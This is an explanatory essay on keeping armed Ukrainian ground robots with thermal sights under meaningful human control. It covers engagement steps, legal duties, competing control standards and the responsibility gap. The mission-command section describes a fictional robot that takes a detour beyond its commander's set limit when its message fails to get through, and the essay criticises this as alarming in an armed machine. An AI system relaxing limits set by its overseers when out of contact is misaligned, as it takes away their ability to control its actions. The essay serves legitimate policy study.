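# Keeping armed ground robots with thermal and night-vision sights under meaningful human control

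## What armed ground robots do in combat and who decides to fire

An armed ground robot is an uncrewed ground vehicle that carries a weapon. Many of those now fighting in Ukraine are small tracked or wheeled vehicles with a machine gun or a grenade launcher on top. A soldier some distance away drives the vehicle, looks through its cameras and fires the weapon. Armies have mounted remotely fired guns on crewed vehicles for decades, but these robots carry no crew, mostly because of the threat from drones. According to *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, almost nothing can move within 20 kilometres of the front without the enemy spotting and striking it, and Ukraine is short of soldiers.

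Moving the soldier away from the gun changes what he or she knows when firing. An infantryman at a crossroads can hear voices and shout a warning, while a robot's operator works from a screen. At night that screen often shows the picture from a thermal imager, a camera that detects the heat objects emit and so needs no light. Software may already have drawn a box around part of the picture. Lawyers, diplomats and campaigners use the term "meaningful human control" for the demand that people have enough information, time and power over a use of force to decide it and answer for it. Whether a distant operator has these depends on the machine, the mission and who else is passing information to the operator.

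### The parts of the robot

The vehicle at the front is only one part of the system. Ukraine's defence ministry defines the system as a robotic platform, a ground control station, a signal relay and communications equipment, according to Фокус's *Без жодного піхотинця* (2026).

The chassis is simple, with wheels or tracks, a battery and some protection. The ministry announcement *Defence Forces test strike UGVs equipped with two Kalashnikov assault rifles* (2026) describes one model, which Ukrainian units began testing in combat in 2026, as having four airless tyres and a protected hull. The turret on top holds two ordinary rifles and also fits other wheeled and tracked vehicles.

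That turret is a remote weapon station, a motorised gun mount with cameras, which a person aims and fires from a distance. Stations and vehicles often come from different companies, and soldiers mix them. Roman Tkachenko, a co-founder of the Ukrainian robot maker Tencore, said in an interview that he sometimes sees videos of his company's vehicle with a different station from the one it left the factory with (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine's Tencore says UGVs used in “small numbers” in combat roles*). So an assessor who knows only the vehicle's name knows little about its gun, camera or software.

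The robot has daylight cameras for driving and aiming as well as a thermal imager. Some night sights are image intensifiers, which amplify faint visible and near-infrared light. Because the robot's cameras sit close to the ground, a fold in the terrain or a line of bushes can block much of their view. Crews therefore like to have a reconnaissance drone overhead, as Defence24's *28 robots for an assault* (2026) explains.

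The Droid TW 12.7, a tracked Ukrainian robot with a 12.7 mm Browning heavy machine gun, has a ballistic computer, according to Dagens' *Ukrainian drone takes out an entire Russian position*. Such a computer helps the operator hit a target by correcting the aim for distance and bullet drop, but it does not assess whether the target should be fired on.

A data link carries video to the operator and commands to the robot by radio, satellite or fibre-optic cable, all of which can fail. The operator may be in a dugout near the line or much further away. In the New York Times article *Killer robots are coming, and the battlefield will never look the same*, Varenikova reports on an assault in Kupiansk whose drivers and pilots worked from a city far from the front. Several people usually work with a robot in combat, including drone pilots and a commander.

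### One engagement from start to finish

An engagement is the sequence from finding a target to firing at it and assessing the result. Defence Blog's *Ukrainian armed UGV destroys Russian armored vehicle* relays a statement of 10 December, with thermal footage, in which Ukraine's 5th Assault Brigade described one. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, lists what is probably the same fight under November. Russian troops in an MT-LB, a Soviet-era tracked carrier, were preparing to storm the brigade's positions in the dark. The brigade's crews activated their Droid robots.

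1. Search and detection, the point at which somebody knows that something is there. An operator spotted the carrier through the thermal imager. Software can now help with this step. DevDroid, which makes the Droid, has added a system that uses several cameras, including thermal ones, to help operators detect people and movement at longer range, according to the Lowy Institute.

2. Recognition (it is a person, or a vehicle) and identification (it is a particular type). The operator took the shape for an MT-LB with troops aboard. Target-recognition software can do part of this too: it marks objects in an image, labels them and gives each label a confidence score. No label settles whether the law allows an attack.

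3. The decision to fire. Ukrainian soldiers consistently describe this as a person's job. For this fight the brigade said that the operator saw the carrier moving into the "kill zone", and Defence Blog then writes that the Droid opened fire. Remote firing by the operator is the natural reading, though neither spells out who gave the command.

4. Aiming. The ballistic computer does some of this, and software can also keep a gun on a moving object. In UA.News' *Ukrainian ground robot Droid shot down a Russian FPV drone*, the people who posted the video credit an automatic tracking system. The target was a small drone that a pilot flies through its camera, and the post does not establish who selected it.

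5. Firing and watching. Rounds went through the carrier's side, it lost steering, passed within inches of the robot and stopped after more hits to the rear. Each burst can change the target's legal position as well as its physical one, so the operator has to look again.

6. Assessment. The brigade sent a reconnaissance drone, which found dead infantry beside the wreck. Here the drone supplies the picture and people judge it.

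The brigade's account of its own success calls for some caution. Even if the account is accurate, the fight was a fairly easy test of control, because an operator would have little doubt that a tracked armoured vehicle driving at a defended line during an assault is a target. The same gun can also fire at a lone person on foot, who would be much harder to judge in the same spot.

### In the loop, on the loop, autonomous

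A human is in the loop if the weapon fires only after a person approves that engagement, and on the loop if the weapon can fire by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The practical difference is that if the person does nothing, perhaps because he is tired or looking at another screen, the weapon fires only in the second case.

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This includes a weapon with a human on the loop, since nobody has to act for it to fire.

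People in the field use "autonomous" and "in the loop" loosely. For *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, the Washington think tank CSIS interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers, and found that Ukraine has no formal definition of an autonomous weapon system. Ukrainian sources often call a machine autonomous when they mean only that nobody is aboard, or that it can navigate by itself. CSIS describes current practice as human-in-the-loop because operators can override autonomous functions, but overriding is the role of a person on the loop. A claim that a robot keeps a human in the loop can therefore mean either that the gun fires only after an operator approves or that it fires unless an operator stops it.

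Autonomous driving is separate from autonomous firing, though headlines tend to blur the two. UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026) describes an achievement in navigation: a Ukrainian National Guard regiment sent a robot almost 20 kilometres along a preset route without operator intervention. A robot that drives itself can still need a person for every shot, and a gun on a vehicle that a soldier steers by hand could in principle choose its own targets.

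### The legal duties behind the trigger

The rules on whom a soldier may attack are the same at any distance. The main treaty is the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which binds both Russia and Ukraine. It places duties on the people who plan, decide on and carry out an attack, and a commander cannot transfer those duties to a machine.

Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants, civilians directly taking part in hostilities, and military objectives such as weapons, vehicles or a building the enemy is fighting from. An attacker who doubts whether someone is a civilian must treat that person as one, so a label reading "person" is not enough to justify an attack.

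The rule of proportionality forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Judging this requires knowing what is around the target. A carrier can look the same in a cropped image whether it is in an open field or beside an occupied house, but attacking it beside the house could be unlawful because of the expected harm to the people inside.

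Precaution means taking constant care to spare civilians: doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing a means and time of attack that lower the risk, and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be the wrong one. For a robot crew, this can be as simple as waiting for another look from the drone. Defenders of armed robots rightly point out that a crew can wait more safely when it is not under fire.

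People who are hors de combat, meaning out of the fight through surrender, wounds or capture, are protected from attack as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. This protection is hard to apply with any system that relies on appearance, since a wounded soldier wears the same uniform and gives off much the same heat as he did a minute before. In the Kupiansk assault described in Varenikova's report, robots carrying explosives brought down a school with at least nine Russian soldiers inside, and an aerial drone killed one man who crawled out, according to the Ukrainian lieutenant who planned the attack. The person flying the drone had to judge through a camera whether the man was still a lawful target. A soldier leaving a collapsed building may be one, but not if his wounds have put him out of the fight, and the published account does not include enough detail to tell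 whether they had.

### What the robots have done so far

In the best-known case, a robot armed with a machine gun took the place of an infantry post. According to a spokesperson for Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps in Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026), a single Droid TW 12.7 defended a key intersection for 45 days in the summer of 2025, with its operator about 10 kilometres away and no Ukrainian deaths. Drones watched from overhead and reported movement. Once someone had confirmed a threat, the operator received a signal and fired.

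The story is plausible, but its sources have a stake in it. An early version, in Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat robot equipped with Browning 12.7 mm heavy machine gun*, came from the unit's commander in an interview with DevDroid, which sells the robot. Business Insider (2025) could not verify where or when the unit filmed its footage, and reported that the company that ran the robot was launched in September, which seems inconsistent with a summer operation. The robot also may not have held the position continuously for 45 days. In the commander's account, relayed in Defence Leaders' *Ukrainian Combat Robot Holds Frontline Position for Six Weeks*, it went forward each day and withdrew to cover each evening. If so, it worked largely in daylight, and the operation provides little evidence of how well a crew can identify people in the dark.

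On 13 April 2026, Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that ground robots and drones had captured an enemy position without infantry for the first time in the war, and that its occupants had surrendered. Varenikova traces the capture to an assault in the Kharkiv region the previous summer, though many readers took it for a recent event. A Ukrainian article from November 2025, *ЗСУ знищили російські бойові роботи, які мали підсилити окупантів на передовій*, also mentions reports from July of such an operation there. Experts interviewed for The Moscow Times' *Zelensky Says Kyiv Seized a Russian Position With Drones and Robots* (2026) considered the announcement mainly a public relations move.

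The ground robots in that assault each carried about 30 kilograms of explosives. An aerial drone dropped a bomb to help clear the way, and one robot drove in and blew itself up while the others stayed back. A cardboard sign then appeared above the trench with a handwritten message that the men inside wanted to surrender, and two Russian soldiers walked out and were taken prisoner. They survived because someone watching the video understood the sign and kept the remaining robots where they were. Software that only detects soldiers in an image would have marked both men without recognizing that they were surrendering.

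More recent fights involve more machines. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) describes how operators of three aerial drones and two ground robots with large-calibre machine guns killed a five-man Russian squad near Dobropillia. The squad had slipped behind Ukrainian lines and occupied a few small buildings. Civilians may also shelter in such buildings, so what the operators knew about the occupants matters more than it would at a trench.

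In November 2026, Russian channels claimed that 28 Ukrainian robots had attacked near Lyman, 18 with anti-tank launchers, two with automatic grenade launchers and eight with explosive charges. As of 6 November, Defence24 had found no Ukrainian confirmation. If the number is right, the crews had to keep track of all 28 in one action while under interference and drone attack.

### How much of this is fighting

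As far as published figures show, armed ground robots do very little in combat. Ukraine's defence ministry recorded 7,511 ground-robot missions in January 2026 and 31,398 in October, according to Слово и дело's *ВСУ впервые провели более 30 тысяч миссий с помощью НРК* (2026). The ten monthly figures total about 171,000. The ministry describes these as logistics and evacuation missions, in which robots carry ammunition, food and water forward and bring the wounded back.

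Some reports present these totals as combat figures. Varenikova writes that in March 2026 the army carried out more than 9,000 missions with robots that had explosives, machine guns or other weapons. But the ministry's total for March was 9,072 missions of every kind, and dev.ua's *The Defense Forces completed over 9,000 missions using NRC in March* (2026) says that total includes both combat and logistics. So 9,000 cannot be the number of armed missions, and neither can the 2,900 she gives for November 2025.

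UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* reports about 112,000 ground robot missions in the first eight months of 2026, and says soldiers have carried out "dozens" of assault missions with turret-armed robots. That would be roughly one in a thousand or fewer, though the same log may not include all armed missions. The low figure for assault missions is easier to believe because UNITED24 is a Ukrainian state outlet with reason to promote its army's robots.

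Tencore, which has delivered more than 4,000 ground robots to the Ukrainian forces, also has a commercial reason to talk up combat. But Tkachenko told Rozouvan in July 2026 that "a very small number" of them fight, though the number of combat missions is growing every month. The company's director, Maksym Vasylchenko, expected demand for about 40,000 robots of all makes in 2026, according to a BBC report relayed by the Croatian site tportal. He expected at least 10 to 15 percent of them to be armed, which would mean at least 4,000 to 6,000 armed robots. This is a seller's forecast, but its overall scale is not far-fetched, since Interfax-Ukraine's *Наземні роботизовані комплекси виконали понад 100 000 місій на передовій* (2026) reports that more than 22,000 robots were already under contract by August.

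Because the share is small, the evidence on how operators decide whether to fire comes from a few dozen engagements, most of which an army or a manufacturer chose to publicise. Engagements that went wrong are unlikely to be among them.

### Who fires

Ukrainian soldiers consistently tell journalists that the operator decides when to fire. A battalion deputy commander with the call sign Afghan said, in a report relayed by tportal, that modern ground robots can move, observe and detect the enemy by themselves, but the decision to open fire remains with the operator. He cited ethics and international humanitarian law, since a robot might misidentify its target or attack a civilian. In 24 Канал's *Роботы вместо людей*, a sergeant of the 47th Mechanised Brigade said that the operator sits in a dugout, drives the machine out, sees the target and presses the button. He added that there is no point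 in driving out to fire 400 rounds at nothing, and that combat use requires exact coordinates and close work with the infantry.

Olena Kryzhanivska, a defence analyst quoted by Washington Technology, says that Ukrainians oppose letting ground robots decide to kill. One reason for restraint, she says, is that Ukrainian forces operate in places where children and elderly people still live. According to RAND, most of these robots are remotely operated, and any autonomy they have tends to be used for narrow tasks such as highlighting enemy positions.

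There is no good reason to doubt that a person normally presses the button, but it is less clear how much that person decides. In the 45-day defence, drones found the enemy and somebody confirmed the threat before the operator got the signal to fire. The army did not say whether the drone crew, a commander or the operator confirmed it. The operator may have made the judgment about a human being himself, or he may have carried out a judgment that someone else made from a different camera, and his own screen may have shown him too little to disagree.

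The arrangement may not last. CSIS reports that the Ukrainian military's long-term aim is to maximise autonomy wherever it helps and limit human input to engagement decisions. DevDroid is working on robots that can find their own way back if they lose contact with the operator. The report relayed by tportal describes future robots that would travel to a set place by themselves, watch an area, attack the enemy and return to base after a given time, but it does not mention who would approve the attack.

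## Choosing the standard: what counts as meaningful human control

Most people who write about armed robots agree that humans should control them but disagree about what control requires. Nearly every robot engagement that Ukraine has publicised would meet a standard that requires only that a person pressed the button. If the standard also requires that the person knew enough to decide, it is doubtful whether some of those engagements would meet it.

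### Where the phrase came from

In March 2013 a British defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, promised Parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". His ministry's doctrine was less firm. A 2011 note described an uncrewed aircraft that looks for targets and reports them to a supervisor. The note described letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensors as a small technical step, and as entirely legal if the controlling system properly assessed the legal principles.

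Article 36, a British campaign group that works to limit harm from weapons, addressed that mismatch in its April 2013 paper *Killer Robots*. The group asked the government to commit to meaningful human control over individual attacks, and set three requirements. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, why each target was suggested, the aims of the mission and the weapon's effects. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result.

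The idea of human control is slightly older than the phrase "meaningful human control". *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) says the first official reference to the idea was arguably in the 2012 United States directive, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment". Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, credit Article 36 with the phrase. The word "meaningful" was meant to rule out control that consists only of a person pressing a button when a computer prompts them, as Article 36 (2015) explained in a later briefing.

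### Why nobody has agreed a definition

One reason is that people soon shortened "meaningful human control over individual attacks" to "meaningful human control", as UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, noticed in 2014. Readers could then take it to mean control over a weapon system, over its critical functions (selecting and attacking targets) or over each attack. These are different, because an operator who can switch a robot off controls the system but may not have controlled its last burst of fire.

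People also disagree about the legal role of meaningful human control. Horowitz and Scharre, two American defence analysts, describe one camp that sees it as a way to make sure weapons comply with the existing laws of war. The other camp wants an additional rule that would make a weapon illegal if it lacked such control, even if it complied with every existing law. Better drafting would not settle this dispute, because the two camps want the definition to serve different purposes.

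Governments have meanwhile written their own formulas. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion forum, reports that 42 states called for meaningful human control in a joint statement in September 2025. NATO prefers "appropriate levels of judgment and care". The British defence ministry, the target of the 2013 paper, now uses the campaigners' phrase but adds that control comes "through context-appropriate human involvement". *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UN expert group on autonomous weapons has moved to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The added words make agreement easier because each government can decide what is appropriate in its own context, but they give an assessor little help.

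### Approving every engagement

The most demanding position is that a person must approve each use of force shortly before it happens. The philosopher Peter Asaro requires an operator to make a "near-time decision" to start each attack, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, also calls for control over individual attacks, not just whole operations.

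The case for this rests on what the law requires of an attacker. No formula determines when expected civilian harm becomes excessive. Article 36 argues that deciding this takes moral judgment, and that the law draws its force from people who could break the rules and choose to follow them. On this view, something would be lost even if a machine always reached the same answer as a good commander. A more practical argument is that many of the facts that make an attack lawful, such as who is standing next to the target, exist only around the time of the attack.

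An "attack" can include more than one shot. Article 36's *Key elements of meaningful human control* treats it as a unit of legal management and tactical action, and the group accepts that one attack may include several targets. So an operator could plausibly approve an ambush of one armoured column as a single attack. But an hour of firing at anyone who appears would be many attacks, and the operator would need to check the target and its surroundings for each one.

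A person can approve every engagement without having any useful control over the weapon. Horowitz and Scharre imagine someone in a room who fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light bulb comes on. Supporters of the approval standard agree that this is a weakness, so they add conditions about information and time.

Those conditions can be too strict. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of researchers who favour a ban, demanded "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a means of quickly aborting the attack. Horowitz and Scharre reply that people have fought without perfect knowledge of the target area since at least the catapult, and that nobody can recall a thrown rock. A standard that rules out the sling does little to identify what is new in autonomous weapons. Horowitz and Scharre prefer Article 36's word "adequate", which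 they take to mean enough information to judge whether the attack is lawful.

Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, also objects to the terms human "in" and "on" the loop. He thinks they imply continuous oversight of a weapon in action, which even conventional weapons never had. A pilot who fires a missile at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers. Horowitz imagines a future missile that finds its own target after launch and that nobody can overrule. In his view, an accountable person would still have exercised judgment before the shot, because a commander authorised the use of force and an operator launched the missile. He adds that the American directive does not mention a human in the loop. Horowitz worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive in 2023, so he knows the text well but also has a policy to defend.

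Horowitz is right that "in the loop" doesn't specify how long oversight lasts, but the missile is a poor model for a robot guarding a crossroads. A person launches the missile into airspace where a commander expects enemy aircraft, and it finishes its work soon afterward. The robot may fire an hour after anyone last made a decision, at a man who was nowhere near when they made it. Horowitz concedes much of this himself. He calls an autonomous tank one of the hardest systems to create and test, expects it to need a large degree of human oversight, and finds it easier to imagine software that attacks ships and planes than software that judges whether an individual is a combatant. His argument is therefore weakest for a machine gun pointed at people on foot. The loop terms still work well for one narrow purpose, describing what the weapon does if the person does nothing.

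### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft, borrow the idea of "guidance control" from the free-will debate. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who developed the idea, hold people responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. The Delft account applies this to a whole system, including the soldiers, software, screens and procedures, and sets two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

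Tracking requires the system to be demonstrably and verifiably responsive to the relevant human moral reasons in the circumstances. The test comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge and depends on what would have happened if the relevant facts, such as whether children are present at the target, had been different.

1. If children were present, the system would indicate that they were.
2. If no children were present, it would not indicate them.
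3. If either fact changed what the responsible people had reason to do, the system's behaviour would change with it.

A run of correct answers is not enough to meet the standard. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that learned to distinguish photographs of wolves and huskies, apparently without error. The software relied on the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

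For an armed robot, the useful question is whether it would have held its fire if the man in view had been surrendering. If the operator's picture and the software's label would have been the same, the system fails to track surrender, even if the man it shot was a lawful target. An investigation that looks only at the outcome would miss this failure.

Tracing requires at least one person involved in the design or use of the system who understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately blame them for those effects. That person need not be present when the harm happens. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving properly when they crash, but we trace the responsibility back to their decision to drink. Similarly, a commander might be responsible for harm caused by a robot he sent out without ever having checked its night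 camera. Operators have a duty to check whether the system lets them do what they ought to do, and designers have a duty to make such checks possible.

Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, considers the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. He argues that arbitrarily designating the safety driver or a software engineer as responsible afterwards would not satisfy tracing, because the responsible person needs suitable training and a technically feasible way to act.

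It is less clear whose reasons the system should track. They may belong to designers or legislators as well as the operator. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) separates proximal reasons, such as an intention to do something now, from distal ones, which lie further from the action. A system can track the proximal reasons but not the distal ones. For example, a remote-controlled gun that fires at every press of the button follows the operator's immediate intention, but it fails to track the commander's reasons if the commander wanted prisoners and the video was too poor to show a raised hand.

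Kozlovski's own objection is that reasons, once weighed, do not always favour a single course of action. Proportionality seems to be an example. Two conscientious commanders could disagree about whether one probable civilian death is excessive when the target is a mortar, and then it is hard to say what a system that tracked their reasons would do. A defender of the theory could answer that a person should decide such cases. That seems right, but it means that tracking reasons is not enough to determine when a machine should fire.

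Engineers complain that the theory is too abstract. *Meaningful human control* (2021) called for general system properties that would make the two conditions usable, and in 2025 *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* still found too little explicit guidance for safety-critical systems. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that someone has to set a reliability threshold for each purpose, but they don't supply one. They do conclude that a robot that could start attacks unsupervised in an unstructured environment would not be under meaningful human control. They were judging the machines of 2018, and better software could in principle change that conclusion.

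### Control spread over design, planning and use

Armies rarely leave a decision entirely to one person, and some writers think a standard should reflect this. Mark Roorda argues that an autonomous weapon can remain under sufficient control with no operator at the moment of attack, if commanders have followed a proper targeting procedure such as NATO's. Horowitz and Scharre set three requirements: people make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon; they have enough information to ensure that their actions are lawful; and designers, testers and trainers have done enough to make the weapon controllable.

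Their example is an assault on a building, where decisions at three levels matter. A senior commander sets the rules of engagement, a local commander authorises the mission, and a soldier entering a room has a fraction of a second to decide whether the person inside is a civilian. A pilot who bombs a planned target likewise relies on the lawyers, staff officers and commanders who chose it, and each of them is responsible for their own part.

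Horowitz and Scharre's account fits the 45-day defence of the intersection better than the idea of an operator acting alone. On their account, an operator who fires on a signal can have meaningful control even if their own screen shows little, as long as whoever confirmed the threat had good information and the operator had reason to rely on it.

Separate decisions by several people may not amount to a decision about the person who gets shot. An engineer can approve the recognition software, a planner the area and an operator the start time, without any of them considering the farmer who walks in later. Article 36 pointed out in 2013 that humans will always set some parameters for a mission, and that this alone is clearly not enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control needn't be close to the shot in time or space, but they think he assumes too readily that current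 procedures will be enough for future weapons.

Horowitz and Scharre answer that relying on others doesn't mean trusting them blindly, and that in practice there must be a clearly identifiable person who decides to use lethal force. With that condition, the spread-out version is workable. The assessor can check whether anyone can name that person for a particular engagement and show what he or she knew. Planned targeting works better against things that stay in place, such as bridges, than against people on foot, who move.

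### Meaningful human command

Some military researchers want to replace the word "control". Devitt (2023) notes in *Meaningful Human Command* that some autonomous systems act too fast for a person to follow, and others do so little for so long that nobody could stay attentive. She proposes that people think carefully beforehand and record their conclusions in an order, much as patients write down which treatments they would accept if they became unable to decide.

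Hepworth and colleagues base their version on mission command, the practice in many Western armies of telling subordinates what to achieve and letting them work out how. The commander states a purpose, sets limits and says how much risk is acceptable, and the robot acts within those bounds as a human subordinate would. They object to meaningful human control because it relies on a link that an enemy can disrupt, slows decisions that need to be fast, and removes the autonomy the army bought the machine for. They add that armies already assign responsibility through command.

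Their example is a fictional robot that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. Its commander orders it to notify him, with a recommendation, if a deviation would add more than 5 percent to the journey time. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 percent. The robot's message fails to get through, and the robot takes the detour anyway. The commander approves partway through the detour.

This is sensible behaviour for an ambulance. It would be alarming in an armed robot, because the machine relaxed a limit when it couldn't reach the person who had set it. A commander can't undo a shot by ordering the robot back, as they could with an unwanted detour.

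Mission command also depends on mutual trust, and Hepworth and colleagues accept that a machine cannot trust anyone. They replace mutual trust with the commander's confidence in a system that others have trained, evaluated and certified. But a commander gives a sergeant freedom partly because the sergeant can recognise a situation the order did not anticipate and see when following the order would be a crime. Confidence in a machine's reliability on known tasks does not extend to that kind of judgement.

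Supporters can fairly reply that commanders have always answered for events out of their sight, and that an order to a robot can be as narrow as the commander likes. The idea seems sound for a narrow order, such as to fire only at one named bunker. But such an order leaves the robot hardly any initiative, and giving robots initiative was the reason for moving from control to command. The proposal makes a decent case for letting robots choose their own route but offers little reason to let them choose which people to shoot.

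### The responsibility gap

All four standards require in some way that a person answer for the result. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues that this requirement can't be met with a truly autonomous weapon. He asks whom to hold responsible if such a weapon does something that would normally count as a war crime. In outline, his argument is as follows.

1. A war can be just only if someone can justly answer for the deaths in it.
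2. Nobody can justly answer for a death that they could neither foresee nor prevent.
3. The designers built the weapon to make its own choices, so they may be unable to foresee a particular wrongful killing.
4. The commander sent the weapon out but did not choose the target, and may have had no way to stop it.
5. The weapon itself is not something that anyone can meaningfully blame or punish.
6. So nobody can justly answer for the death, and using the weapon is unethical.

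Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, defines a responsibility gap as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible. Horowitz and Scharre point to a case that comes close, in which an American Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft over Iraq in 2003 and killed the pilots.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. This would at least give the victims' families somebody to face. Whether it closes the responsibility gap depends on the kind of responsibility that matters. Kozlovski distinguishes answerability, having to explain and justify an action, from accountability, being a fair target for blame. A general can volunteer to explain and even to resign, but he can't make himself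 blameworthy for a fault he had no means of knowing about.

Others deny that there is a gap. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects Sparrow's argument and finds nothing wrong with autonomous weapons in principle. Hepworth and colleagues say that a chain of human decisions always leads to the deployment of a weapon, so there is always a chain of responsibility. This is true but doesn't quite answer Sparrow's point, because it may be that no one in the chain could have foreseen the wrongful shot.

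Command responsibility is a better reply. Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I require commanders to prevent and deal with breaches by their subordinates, and a commander can be liable for ignoring information that should have warned him. If he knows that a robot's software confuses wounded men with men still fighting, and he sends the robot to a place full of wounded, he could foresee the result and there is no gap in responsibility. But the doctrine fits imperfectly because it covers crimes by human subordinates, and software cannot commit a crime. It is usually simpler to judge the commander on his own duty to verify targets and take precautions before he orders an attack.

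Even then, in some cases nobody is criminally responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that criminal responsibility typically requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. If a competent team tested a robot thoroughly and it then fired because of a fault that nobody could have found, a court should acquit everyone involved.

Under Article 91 of the same treaty, a state is still responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, and may have to pay compensation for violations, regardless of which soldier was at fault or whether a prosecutor can convict one. State responsibility can therefore lead to compensation for victims and push a government to withdraw a bad weapon. But Sparrow thinks a just war requires an individual who can be held responsible, and state responsibility doesn't provide one. Whether it mostly closes the gap depends on whether compensation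 and reform are enough, or every wrongful killing needs a culprit.

The responsibility gap is probably narrower than Sparrow suggests, since most wrongful shots by the robots now in use would be foreseeable. Armies know that people surrender, that they get wounded and that civilians wander into the fighting. A commander who lets software fire without providing for any of this is reckless in the ordinary sense. The gap can also exist when a human fires the weapon. If an operator has two seconds and a blurred picture to decide from, it is unfair to blame him for the mistake, even if his name is in the log.

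### Five questions for one engagement

Hepworth and colleagues list four elements that recur in existing definitions: trained people with good information, the means and time to intervene, a predictable system, and accountability. Treating the means and the time to intervene as separate elements gives five questions. They apply to each engagement separately, because the same robot can be under meaningful human control at noon but not at midnight.

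1. What does the person know? They need enough about the target, the surroundings and the weapon's effects to judge whether this attack is lawful.
2. How long do they have? The Cove sketches a commander with ninety seconds to authorise a strike that software has recommended, of which the legal adviser gets thirty. That may be plenty for a tank in a field and hopeless for a man in a doorway.
3. Can they refuse or stop? The person needs a working control and the authority to use it, and someone who is punished for hesitating has only the control.
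4. Does the system behave predictably? The operator should know what it will do here, in this weather and with this link, including when it fails.
5. Who answers? There should be a named person who could have foreseen a wrongful result and prevented it.

A good answer to one question doesn't make up for a bad answer to another. For example, the man with the light bulb can refuse to press, but he doesn't know when he should refuse.

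The first case is a remotely fired shot. At three in the morning, an operator ten kilometres away sees a warm human shape at the edge of a field. A drone crew reports that the man left an enemy trench carrying a rifle. The operator therefore knows something about the man's status, though perhaps not whether he has since been hit. The robot has no crew aboard to protect, so the operator can probably wait for another look unless nearby infantry depend on his fire. The gun fires only if he acts, and it shoots roughly where he aims, subject to the video delay. He is responsible for firing, the drone crew for its report, and the commander for the orders both were following.

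This is meaningful control if the operator can ask for that second look and can refuse to fire. If his orders are to fire whenever the drone crew signals, the crew is making the decision, and the first three questions apply to them.

Suppose that at two o'clock a commander approved a 200-metre stretch of tree line as a zone where the robot's software could fire at any person who entered, after a drone had found no civilians there. At three o'clock the software fires at someone. The commander knew a good deal about the zone when he approved it and had ample time to consider it, but he knows nothing about this person and had no time to consider whether to fire at him. He can cancel his approval while the link works, but only if something prompts him to. The software may be predictable in that it reliably shoots at every human shape, but that includes a wounded soldier crawling away or a villager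 looking for a lost dog. The commander answers for approving the zone, and he could easily have foreseen that either might be there. If the robot had fired outside the zone because of a fault that no reasonable test would have revealed, perhaps only the state would answer for it.

The second shot fails on knowledge, time and the power to stop, and it still fails even though the line of accountability is clear. It would have come closer to passing if the commander had limited the software to tracked armoured vehicles on a road that civilians had left, since such vehicles leave less doubt than people on foot. But he still would not have known whether the next carrier was bringing troops forward or taking wounded men back.

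## What thermal and night-vision sensors can show

At night, an operator with no drone overhead knows only what the robot's cameras can show about a target. The picture usually comes from a thermal imager or an image intensifier, which fail in different ways, so an assessor needs to know which one the operator was using.

### How a thermal imager forms a picture

Everything gives off infrared radiation, and a warm object gives off more than a cold one of the same material. The lens of a thermal imager focuses this radiation onto a grid of small detectors, each of which supplies one pixel. In the cheaper, uncooled cameras, the radiation slightly warms each detector and changes its electrical resistance, which the electronics turn into a shade of grey. *The Targeting Task Performance (TTP) Metric*, a US Army technical report (Vollmerhausen and Jacobs, 2004), gives the working wavelengths as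 3 to 5 and 8 to 12 micrometres, two bands that pass through air well. Both are longer than the wavelengths of visible light, which end at about 0.7 micrometres.

A thermal image resembles a black-and-white film, but a bright patch means more radiation, not a lighter colour. Some cameras tint warm areas orange or red, but these tints are unrelated to the object's real colours. The operator therefore can't see what colour an armband is. Print mostly disappears too, because ink and paper are at the same temperature and radiate about equally well. The two Russians who surrendered to robots in the Kharkiv region used a handwritten cardboard sign, which a thermal camera would probably have shown as a blank rectangle. A red cross painted on a vehicle or the word "press" on a vest probably wouldn't show up either.

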